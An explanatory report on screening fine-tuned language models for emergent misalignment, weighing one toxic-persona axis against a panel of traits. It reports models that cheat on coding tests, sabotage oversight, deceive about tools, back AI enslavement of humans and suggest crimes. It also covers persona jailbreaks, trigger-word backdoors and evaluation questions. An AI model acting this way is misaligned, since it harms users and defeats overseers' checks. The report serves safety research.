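# One general misalignment axis or a wide panel of traits for screening fine-tuned language models

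## What is screened after fine-tuning, and the two ways to screen it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a working language model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as a firm's support conversations or clinical notes in a house style. The usual form, supervised fine-tuning, uses pairs of requests and answers. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places this among the stages of "post-training" that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Many developers use LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

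Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour outside the task it was trained on, because the same weights produce every answer. Training a model to write one kind of code may also change how it answers a question about a marriage. A developer who tests only the task will miss these side effects. Screening a fine-tuned model means looking for them by comparing the model's traits before and after training. A trait is a stable tendency in behaviour, such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) or hallucination (inventing facts).

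### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of such a side effect comes from a group led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, who released a preprint in February 2025 and an extended account in *Nature* in January 2026. In the *Nature* paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As intended, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks, but it also gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to code. It said that AIs should enslave humans when asked for its philosophical thoughts about AIs, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0%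 for the original GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini showed almost no misalignment.

Betley and colleagues coined the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain. Other groups have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports.

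The control experiments are more informative about the cause of the misalignment than the headline figure is. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply, but left its answers to ordinary questions largely unchanged. In the most informative control, the team kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. The broad misalignment did not follow. Betley and colleagues take this to mean that the intent implied by the training data matters, as well as the content of the answers. Since training on the same answers can produce a harmful model or a harmless one, inspecting those answers is not enough, and screeners also have to examine the model itself.

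The secure-code comparison is loose because the secure set shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure set, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They prefer a matched benign control, which is a second model fine-tuned on the same prompts with harmless answers, because any difference between the two models then comes from the answers alone.

### Eight questions and a judge

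A behavioural test prompts a model and scores its responses. Most work on emergent misalignment has adopted the same test, which uses eight free-form questions now known as Betley-8, none of which asks for anything harmful. The questions cover the model's wish, a user's boredom, three philosophical thoughts about AIs, a quick way to make money, what the model would do as ruler of the world, a dinner party, gender roles, and a husband the user is tired of.

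*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* samples answers at temperature 1, a setting at which repeated runs give different replies, and uses a second model, GPT-4o, to judge each one. Its supplement prints both judging prompts. The judge rates how well the answer accords with human values under one prompt and how coherent it is under the other, both from 0 to 100. The coherence prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the answer is right or kind. Each score is an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. Answers with coherence below 50 are excluded, and the model's misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers with an alignment score below 30. Fine-tuning can also damage a model so that it produces gibberish, and the coherence filter keeps those answers from being counted as misaligned.

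The rate depends on these choices. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used 44 prompts and a stricter grader, which counts malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts but not a mere wish for more power. A score of 20% on that test therefore measures something different from 20% on Betley-8. The rate also depends on the answer format. When Betley and colleagues required answers as Python code, it rose in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed aligned on the plain questions. They also trained models that misbehave only when a particular trigger word is present. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad yet uneven across evaluation questions, so the result of an eight-question test depends heavily on which questions it uses.

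### Trait directions and drift

The alternative to scoring answers is to read the model's internal state. Each layer of a model represents each token of text as a list of numbers called an activation, which has 3,584 or 4,096 entries in the mid-sized open models discussed below. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Human concepts may correspond to directions in such a space, an idea Lambert traces to Word2vec, an early system for representing words. In Word2vec, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen".

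To find a direction for a trait, researchers collect activations under prompts that call for the trait and under prompts that oppose it, average each group, and subtract. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, write five system prompts (standing instructions to the model) for each side and combine each with 30 varied questions. That gives 150 activations on either side, which they read at the last token of the input, in one chosen layer. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the two averages, the trait direction is

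d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The double bars stand for length. Dividing each direction by its length makes it one unit long, so readings on different traits share a scale.

Recipes for finding a trait's direction vary, so two teams that both report a "sycophancy direction" may have different vectors, even in the same model. Lambert describes averaging over the tokens of the model's response and leaving the resulting vector at its original length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies that recipe to 240 character traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic". *Persona Dosing* (2026) compares the plain difference of averages with two alternatives: the direction in which the paired differences vary most, and the direction along which a simple classifier best separates the two groups.

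Drift is the movement along a direction between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Nghiem and colleagues run 115 neutral prompts through both, average the activations, and compute

drift = (h_after · d) − (h_before · d)

where the dot product measures how far an activation reaches along d. They extract d once, from the model before fine-tuning, so the ruler stays fixed while the model changes.

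An invented example, with three dimensions in place of four thousand, shows what drift measures. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3, 5) under sycophantic prompts and (2, 2, 3) under prompts that oppose sycophancy. The difference is (2, 1, 2), and dividing it by its length, 3, gives d = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). On neutral prompts the original model averages (1, 2, 2), whose projection onto d is 8/3. After a first fine-tune the average is (3, 2, 3) and the projection is 14/3, so the model has drifted towards sycophancy by 14/3 − 8/3 = 2. A separate fine-tune of the original model gives an average of (2, 0, 2). Both fine-tunes move the average the same total distance (the square root of 5, about 2.24), but the second leaves the projection at 8/3. Its drift is zero because drift measures only the part of a change that lies along d.

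To compare different models, Nghiem and colleagues also divide drift by the length of the original average activation, which varies by a factor of about 80 across the models they study. In the example that length is 3, so the first fine-tune's drift becomes 0.67. Nghiem and colleagues examine activations rather than answers partly because a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

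### Latents, steering and ablation

Researchers build a trait direction by choosing a trait, such as sycophancy, and then computing a vector for it. With a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, they find the directions first and name them afterwards. An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each component, called an SAE latent or feature, has its own direction in the activation space. Researchers name a latent by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with about 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o, then ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after a harmful fine-tune. They found the "toxic persona" latent this way, and it is a leading candidate for a general marker of misalignment.

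A latent or direction that rises in misaligned models may accompany the bad behaviour without causing it, so researchers test for a causal role by intervening. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations as it writes, h + αd, where α sets the strength. In Lambert's account of a model steered along a vector for "evil", an α of 0.5 makes its advice slightly less ethical, 1.5 brings out manipulation and deception, and 2.5 gives extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. A negative α suppresses the trait. Ablation removes the direction altogether by replacing h with h − (h · d)d, which has no component along d. If steering an ordinary model produces the behaviour, and ablation or negative steering removes it from a misaligned one, the direction plays a causal role. Steering is crude, though. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025),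 a plain-language companion to the work of Wang and colleagues, reports that answers steered hard enough to be misaligned are sometimes incoherent or break off abruptly.

### How a screen errs

A screen flags a model when its measurement crosses a threshold. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous models that the screen misses, and the false positive rate is the share of safe models that it flags. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous model scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

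A good AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor on LoRA fine-tunes and then applied it unchanged to models with all their weights fine-tuned. The monitor still ranked checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) well, and its AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but it missed more than 21% of the dangerous ones because the old threshold no longer fit.

When dangerous fine-tunes are rare, even an accurate screen can also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 fine-tunes, of which 10 are dangerous, and the false positive and false negative rates are both 2%. The screen will catch nearly all of the 10 but will also flag about 20 of the 990 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

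All these figures depend on already knowing which models are dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues label a checkpoint dangerous when its misalignment rate on the Betley protocol exceeds 6%. Error rates based on that label measure how well a screen predicts answers to the Betley questions, but not whether it would detect a model that has only become sycophantic.

### One axis or a panel

The first approach reads a general misalignment axis, which is a single direction, latent or score meant to show how broadly misaligned a model has become. It assumes that harmful fine-tunes push models in much the same way, whatever the training data, so one reading with one threshold will catch them. The second approach uses a trait panel, which measures each trait separately. It assumes that traits can move independently and that a developer needs to know which ones moved. The panel of Domingues and colleagues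 covers eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It produces a misalignment profile with a separate entry for each shift.

Whether a screen uses one axis or a panel is separate from whether it looks inside the model or tests its behaviour. The Betley-8 rate is a behavioural test that produces a single number. Nghiem and colleagues measure a panel of seven trait directions inside the model, then use all seven in a formula that predicts one misalignment rate, the kind of output an axis gives. The choice between an axis and a panel depends on how many independent things change in a bad fine-tune, which researchers study using principal components and estimates of effective dimensionality.

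### Three jobs for a screen

Whether one number is enough also depends on what the developer uses it for. Raising an alarm is the least demanding use. The screen is quick and runs often, and flagged models go on to slower tests, so a false alarm leads to one extra round of testing. OpenAI proposes this use as an "early warning system" for training. Nghiem and colleagues call their monitor a canary and say that it detects the onset of misalignment but doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

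Identifying what went wrong takes more information than detecting that something did. A developer who has to repair a dataset or warn customers needs to know whether the model now deceives people, discriminates against them or makes things up. Domingues and colleagues built their benchmark to help research move from detecting misalignment to understanding it. A panel is clearly better for this purpose, provided its entries measure what their labels suggest. That is less certain for internal directions because they overlap, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating their seven as cleanly separated probes of behaviour.

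Clearing a model for release is the hardest use of a screen, because a clean result has to mean that the model has no important faults, including ones the screen doesn't measure. False negatives are therefore the most worrying errors. A model that misbehaves only on a trigger word could pass the Betley questions if none of them contains it, and Nghiem and colleagues say their results can't guarantee anything about deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognise an evaluation. Their monitor also failed when the model was already misaligned before fine-tuning. Drift is the change from the starting model, so it can be small even when the fine-tuned model is misaligned.

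## The case for one axis that marks misaligned fine-tunes

The best evidence that different kinds of bad training change a model in the same way comes from Wang and colleagues (June 2025; ICLR 2026). They found a toxic persona latent in GPT-4o that rose more in every broadly misaligned fine-tune they compared than in any aligned one. Their steering experiments indicate that this latent helps cause the misalignment, and in some cases it rose before the standard test detected anything wrong.

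### Broad misalignment from nine fields

The team needed bad fine-tunes with little in common. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science), then write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each. In one question, a sauna user asks about frequent nosebleeds. The correct answer suggests drinking water and seeing a doctor. The obviously wrong one recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends an aspirin before each session to thin the blood, which sounds medical but would make the bleeding worse. A ninth field, code, had only a secure and an insecure version. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each of the 26 resulting datasets.

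Every wrong-answer dataset produced broad misalignment, and no correct-answer dataset did. Subtly wrong health advice led to a misalignment score of 61.5% on Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts, against 17.7% for insecure code. They doubt that insecure code is a milder kind of bad data, because they generated it differently and because code-trained models tend to answer in code, which their grader doesn't count as misaligned. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are harder to catch by reading through the training data.

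The effect appeared with or without safety training. A "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets back only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers produced broad misalignment in several fields, most strongly in a helpful-only version of the model.

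The reinforcement learning result is important to the argument for a single axis. Six thousand example answers contain enough information for a model, in principle, to pick up a bad character detail by detail, but a score contains very little. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it before the bad training starts. If that is right, a screen can look for that representation, whatever the training data was about.

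### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To look for it, the team used what they call model diffing, which compares a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. They trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model, the text predictor before any assistant training, because they expected the concepts that govern generalization to form at that stage. The SAE takes activations from the middle layer and represents each token with 64 active latents. The team then applied the same SAE, unchanged, to the original GPT-4o and to the fine-tuned versions.

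The ranking orders latents by how much their activation rose on the evaluation prompts, averaged over nine misaligned models. One of these models was trained on insecure code, and the other eight were each trained on a different set of obviously wrong advice. A latent's number is its place in this ranking, so latent 10, the toxic persona latent, had the tenth-largest average increase. The top 1,000 of the 2.1 million latents went on to the next stage.

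The team next tested which of the 1,000 latents could produce misalignment. They steered the original GPT-4o with each latent in turn, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation in that layer. They then tested the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment at more strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. To make the comparison fair, they kept the greatest strength for each latent at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.

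Ten latents most strongly controlled misalignment, led by latent 10. Steering with it raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0% to 57%, close to the effect of fine-tuning on bad health advice. The next three latents all relate to sarcasm, and steering with them produced scores of 43% for sarcastic advice (latent 89), 38% for satire (latent 31) and 23% for sarcasm in fiction (latent 55). The weakest of the ten reached 6%. Subtracting latent 10 from misaligned models reduced their misalignment by varying amounts. According to OpenAI's companion post, it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but left some in the model trained on bad legal advice.

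The last step was to work out what latent 10 represents. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two wartime German airmen joking about the people they had shot at. In logs of real chats, it is most active on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It responds more strongly to jailbreaks that give the model a lawless character to play than to other jailbreaks. Its peak activation distinguishes these "persona jailbreaks" from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. This is the main reason for calling it a persona latent, since a latent for harmful subject matter in general should not separate the two kinds of jailbreak so well.

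### How cleanly latent 10 separates the models

Wang and colleagues plotted each fine-tune's misalignment score against its increase in latent 10. The models trained on correct answers all had misalignment scores of exactly zero and smaller increases than any of the misaligned models, so the latent's AUROC on this collection of models is 1. The team could classify models accurately from the latent's average activation on a single evaluation prompt, whereas a behavioural test has to sample and grade many answers. Everyday requests from a public instruction dataset separated the models less well than the evaluation prompts did.

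A perfect score on these models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team picked latent 10 partly for having risen in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a fairer test because they played no part in the ranking, and latent 10 also classified them correctly. However, they share their questions and method of generation with the other advice models.

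The aligned models in the plot were also easy cases, because all of them had been trained on correct answers to serious questions. A harder test would include harmless fine-tunes on crime fiction or satire, where a latent for villainous characters might become more active even if the model isn't misaligned. Without such cases, the plot provides little evidence about false positives. All of these readings come from GPT-4o, so they don't show whether other models have an equivalent latent.

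### Why one feature would mark so many failures

Wang and colleagues attribute the common signal to what a model learns in pre-training. Predicting text from books and the internet means predicting what many kinds of people would write, including cheats, trolls and villains. On their account, the model learns to represent these characters, or personas, each with habits that go together.

Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the model on bad advice about car maintenance. Training could make the bad answers more probable by changing what the model represents about brakes, batteries and oil, one item at a time. Or it could strengthen a persona that gives bad advice about everything, which helps with all 6,000 examples at once. But strengthening that persona also strengthens its other habits. When the team asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began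 with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. As a rule of thumb for predicting such effects, OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

The team tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with latent 10 and measuring its loss on each dataset. Loss is lower when the model gives the example answers a higher probability. It fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening this latent alone therefore moves GPT-4o towards the wrong answers, so gradient-based training on those answers would tend to strengthen it.

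The same measurement might screen a dataset before anyone trains on it. Wang and colleagues used the change in loss to tell wrong advice from correct advice. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 prompts.

Reasoning models offer a different kind of evidence because they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In these chains, the original o3-mini often refers to its role as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes referred to another character, such as a "bad boy" persona, "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a name from a well-known jailbreak. This happened in only a small minority of chains, but clearly more often than in models rewarded for correct answers.

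Other research fits the idea that broad misalignment is easy for models to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports experiments in which a general form of misalignment reached a lower loss than a narrow one and was more robust to perturbation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a shared set of persona directions exists before any bad fine-tuning, but leaves open whether it comes from pre-training or later assistant training.

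*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a rival account, in which bad fine-tuning damages a model's capacity to simulate different characters and keep each one consistent. It tests this by having models fill in a questionnaire on moral values while playing various roles, then measuring how far the answers differ between roles and how steady they stay within one. If collapse fully explained the misalignment, a screen would do better to measure consistency than to read a latent for one bad character. The steering results make a full explanation of this kind unlikely for GPT-4o, since adding a single direction produces the misbehaviour and subtracting that direction suppresses much of it. But the two accounts can both be partly true.

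OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) adds a complication within the persona account. Several of the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice relate to answering questions and giving practical advice. The largest fall was in latent −1, which is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering misaligned models toward this latent reduced misalignment to below 1% in all of them, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But for many of the latents that restore good behaviour this way, suppressing them in the original GPT-4o caused only limited misalignment.

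So a bad fine-tune strengthens a toxic persona and weakens the usual assistant one, and latent 10 measures only the first change. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default. If so, a fall in latent −1 might reveal a model that has adopted an unwanted persona that is not toxic and leaves latent 10 low.

### Warning before the test score moves

An internal reading is most useful when it shows something that a behavioural test misses. To look for such a case, Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad, using insecure code in one series and subtly wrong health advice in the other.

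The misalignment score stayed at or very near zero until bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data, when mild misalignment appeared. Latent 10 had already risen substantially at 5% in both series. A developer whose dataset was 5% insecure code would therefore have seen little or no misalignment on the 44 prompts, but a clear increase in the latent.

This is strong support for an internal reading. Latent 10 gave an earlier warning than the test of broad misalignment, but a developer could also run other behavioural tests. On a wider set of tests, the rate of vulnerabilities in the model's code was the first measure to exceed its normal level as the share of insecure code grew. A developer who tested the fine-tuned task itself might therefore also have noticed a problem early. The advantage of latent 10 is that a developer doesn't have to guess which task to test.

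It is also unclear whether a model trained on 5% bad data is dangerous. If it behaves well everywhere, the alarm is a false positive for the model, though it still correctly flags a problem in the dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest using the latent to help audit training data. The sarcasm latents seemed less useful for this, and the rise in latent 10 doesn't identify which examples are bad.

Further training on good data can largely reverse misalignment. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The activation of latent 10 also fell, but it did not return to its original level after the health advice. The model trained on health advice was also still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the remaining activation accompanied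 bad behaviour that the 44 prompts barely detected.

### Models that learn to cheat

The data mixtures all contain the kind of bad data that the team had used to find latent 10. Reward hacking, which developers can teach by accident, is a harder and more realistic case. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code.

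Wang and colleagues studied a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 synthetic answers that cheat on coding tests. They also studied a model in the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning, because its grader didn't catch the changes to the tests. They compared each with a control model trained on similar tasks without the cheating. All the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so a screen that relied on that test would have passed them.

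Three narrower tests gave a different result. The first counts confident answers to questions that require a tool the model doesn't have. The second gives the model a chance to remove a safety check in pursuit of another goal. The third uses questions about events too recent to be in the model's training data. The figures are percentages of bad responses.

| Test | GPT-4o trained to cheat | GPT-4o control | o3-mini that cheats | o3-mini control |
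|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about tools | 17.8 | 6.6 | 27.1 | 17.3 |
| Sabotage of oversight | 45.7 | 22.9 | 32.8 | 10.4 |
| Hallucinated facts | 8.3 | 4.3 | 65.8 | 63.4 |

Every score was higher in the cheating models, although the difference in hallucination for o3-mini was negligible. Latent 10 was also more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its control. So a latent selected to detect one kind of misalignment also detected another kind, which the test used to select it had missed completely. This result is the paper's strongest evidence for a general axis.

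Latent 10 was less active in the cheating model than in the broadly misaligned ones, so a threshold based on bad-advice models could miss a reward hacker. The latent also explains the behaviour only partly. Steering GPT-4o with it increased sabotage of oversight and hallucination, but not deception about tools. When the team repeated the diffing procedure on the cheating model, they found two more latents. One is active on conversations in which a character lies, and it was the second-best of all at increasing deception about tools. The other is active on descriptions of crimes, and it was the best at increasing sabotage. A developer could have used latent 10 to flag this model for investigation, but would have needed the other two as well to fix it.

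### Harms that latent 10 does not track

Wang and colleagues also tested their models on 179 prompts covering a broader range of behaviours, to see what the single misalignment score leaves out. The results form a misalignment profile for each model. The table shows part of these profiles, in percent, for the original GPT-4o, GPT-4o steered with two of the latents, and three fine-tunes. Both advice models in the table were fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers.

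| Behaviour | GPT-4o | Steered, toxic persona (10) | Steered, satire (31) | Wrong maths | Wrong health advice | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0 | 57 | 38 | 61 | 60 | 20 |
| Illegal recommendations | 0 | 54 | 43 | 95 | 96 | 14 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 22 | 89 | 84 | 12 |
| Hallucinated facts | 0 | 16 | 81 | 98 | 100 | 68 |
| Harm to vulnerable users | 1 | 34 | 59 | 88 | 88 | 22 |
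| Avoiding oversight | 1 | 31 | 40 | 56 | 17 | 13 |
| Wrong ranking of résumés | 0 | 0 | 20 | 67 | 0 | 0 |

Steering with latent 10 strongly increases illegal recommendations but has no effect on factual errors. The latent can therefore work well as a sign of malice, but not as a check on accuracy. Steering with the satire latent causes factual errors at a rate of 22%, far below the rates in the two advice models. None of the ten latents reproduces the profile of any fine-tune.

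The maths and health models have similar overall scores, 61% and 60%, but the maths model ranks résumés wrongly 67% of the time and the health model never does. The maths model is also more than three times as likely to avoid oversight. An employer choosing one of these models to sort job applications would not see these differences in the overall score.

Some of these numbers are hard to interpret without a matched benign control. Hallucination in particular rises with any fine-tuning, harmless or not, so insecure code may not have caused all of the 68% in its column.

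Other latents provide some of the missing information. Training on obviously wrong answers raises the activation of the latent for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models give more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong answers tends to raise the activation of a latent for understatement instead. This suggests that reading several latents together could indicate what kind of fault a model has. However, the comparison for sarcasm in fiction used one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of these links.

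Some fine-tunes also made models worse with little change in latent 10. The helpful-only GPT-4o started with a misalignment score of about 7%, mainly because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users unprompted. Fine-tuning it on ordinary human-written programming data raised the score to 17–19%, but only in areas where it already misbehaved. Fine-tuning the standard GPT-4o on some human-written datasets produced a few misaligned answers and a good deal of incoherence.

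Latent 10 was not very active in models trained on human-written data. That low reading may be correct for the ordinary GPT-4o, since the team suspects that most of these answers are garbled rather than malicious. It is more troubling for the helpful-only model, because unprompted advice to commit suicide is a serious harm whether or not a toxic persona causes it.

### An alarm that still needs other tests

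Wang and colleagues hope for an early warning system that would flag misbehaviour or guide the search for it, possibly in combination with other methods. OpenAI calls the techniques preliminary. The argument for them is that sampling a model's answers may miss behaviour that is very rare or that nobody thought to test for. Wang and colleagues do not propose to replace behavioural tests with latent 10, and their own wider tests revealed what it misses.

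They also say they had an unusually easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, and had prompts that brought it out and a grader that detected it. Their fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained on the base model still described the fine-tuned model well. Real post-training is longer and more varied, and it may change a model's internal representations enough to require other tools. The training data was also so narrow, and its effect so blatant, that misalignment was likely to be among the largest internal changes. In an ordinary fine-tune for a bank or a hospital, many harmless changes could be larger than any change toward misalignment.

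One experiment removed part of this advantage. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent (latent 10) came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A researcher who read the text that activates each of the top 100 latents might well have grown suspicious of latent 10 without knowing about emergent misalignment. Confirming the suspicion is harder, because the steering test measures how much a latent causes a particular behaviour, which requires prompts that bring the behaviour out. The team doesn't know how to run that test for a failure nobody has seen yet.

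## The case for separate coverage of sycophancy, hallucination and other traits

The toxic persona latent indicates malice, but a model can get worse without becoming malicious. It can flatter users, give in to them when they are wrong, or invent facts, all in a friendly tone. A trait panel is useful if faults like these each have their own direction inside the model, and if real training sometimes shifts one of them while the model stays broadly benign. There is good evidence for separate directions, at least for sycophancy. The evidence for isolated shifts is weaker, because most studies of the best-known shifts didn't measure general misalignment.

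### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination as directions

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for extracting "persona vectors", their name for trait directions. Later researchers have reused the method and its main traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues define evil as actively seeking to harm or manipulate humans, and sycophancy as agreeing with the user regardless of correctness. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean the fabrication of information.

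Under these definitions, a model can have any one trait without the others. In an example from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, a user has found a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside, and the evil persona advises taking the cash and returning the empty wallet. In giving this advice, the persona doesn't invent facts or defer to the user's opinion. A model that agrees when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic but shows no ill will.

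Chen and colleagues find each trait's direction by the usual method of subtracting average activations, using five pairs of opposing system prompts and 20 questions. The hallucination direction is therefore the difference between a model's average activations when it is told to make things up and when it is told not to.

The directions also develop at different rates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, then steered with each one to measure how strongly it brought out its trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The evil direction reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction had barely emerged by the end. The four traits were already distinguishable at the earliest checkpoints on a map of the distances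 between their directions.

Later training affected the traits unequally too. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell at the next stage, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Those two fell together, which a supporter of the single axis could fairly cite. These results also concern how easily a direction brings out a trait, not how much of the trait the model shows unprompted.

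### Sycophancy divides into agreement and praise

Even one entry on a trait panel can cover several things. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested this for sycophancy by comparing three behaviours that an observer might put down to one eager-to-please disposition. Write c for the user's claim, y for the model's answer and y\* for the truth. The behaviours are then:

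- sycophantic agreement, where y = c but c ≠ y\*;
- genuine agreement, where y = c = y\*;
- sycophantic praise, where the model heaps praise on the user, whether or not the claim is right.

If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model confirms the answer and calls the user brilliant, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and praise. The team used only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. Otherwise, a model might have agreed with a wrong claim because it couldn't answer the question.

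The researchers built nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of facts such as translations and the countries that cities belong to. In each, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. They also varied the wording of the praise and added phrases that sound like compliments but aren't, such as "perfectly adequate". They then computed a direction for each behaviour in every layer of Qwen3-30B, an open model, by subtracting the average activation without the behaviour from the average with it.

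In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). They diverge from about layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity is down to about 0.07. In layers 20 to 30, the directions separate sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. From layer 30, they partly converge again. The direction for praise stays nearly at a right angle to both in all layers, with similarities below 0.2. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

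The model's middle layers distinguish between agreeing with a truth and agreeing with a falsehood, even when the model goes on to repeat the falsehood. This is surprising because the two kinds of agreement can produce identical text, and a model with a simple bias toward saying yes would need only one "agree" feature.

Two different directions can have the same effects on behaviour, so the team also steered with each one. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points, for the target behaviour and for whichever of the other two behaviours changed most.

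| Model | Steering direction | Change in the target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
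| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

The target behaviour always changed much more than the others. The separation wasn't perfect, with 7.89 points of spillover in Llama, and it didn't hold at every depth. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 11% and 63% of layers met the team's standard for selective steering, which required the target to change by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as anything else. Ablation also separated the behaviours in the later layers, where removing the directions for one made it undetectable but left the other two detectable.

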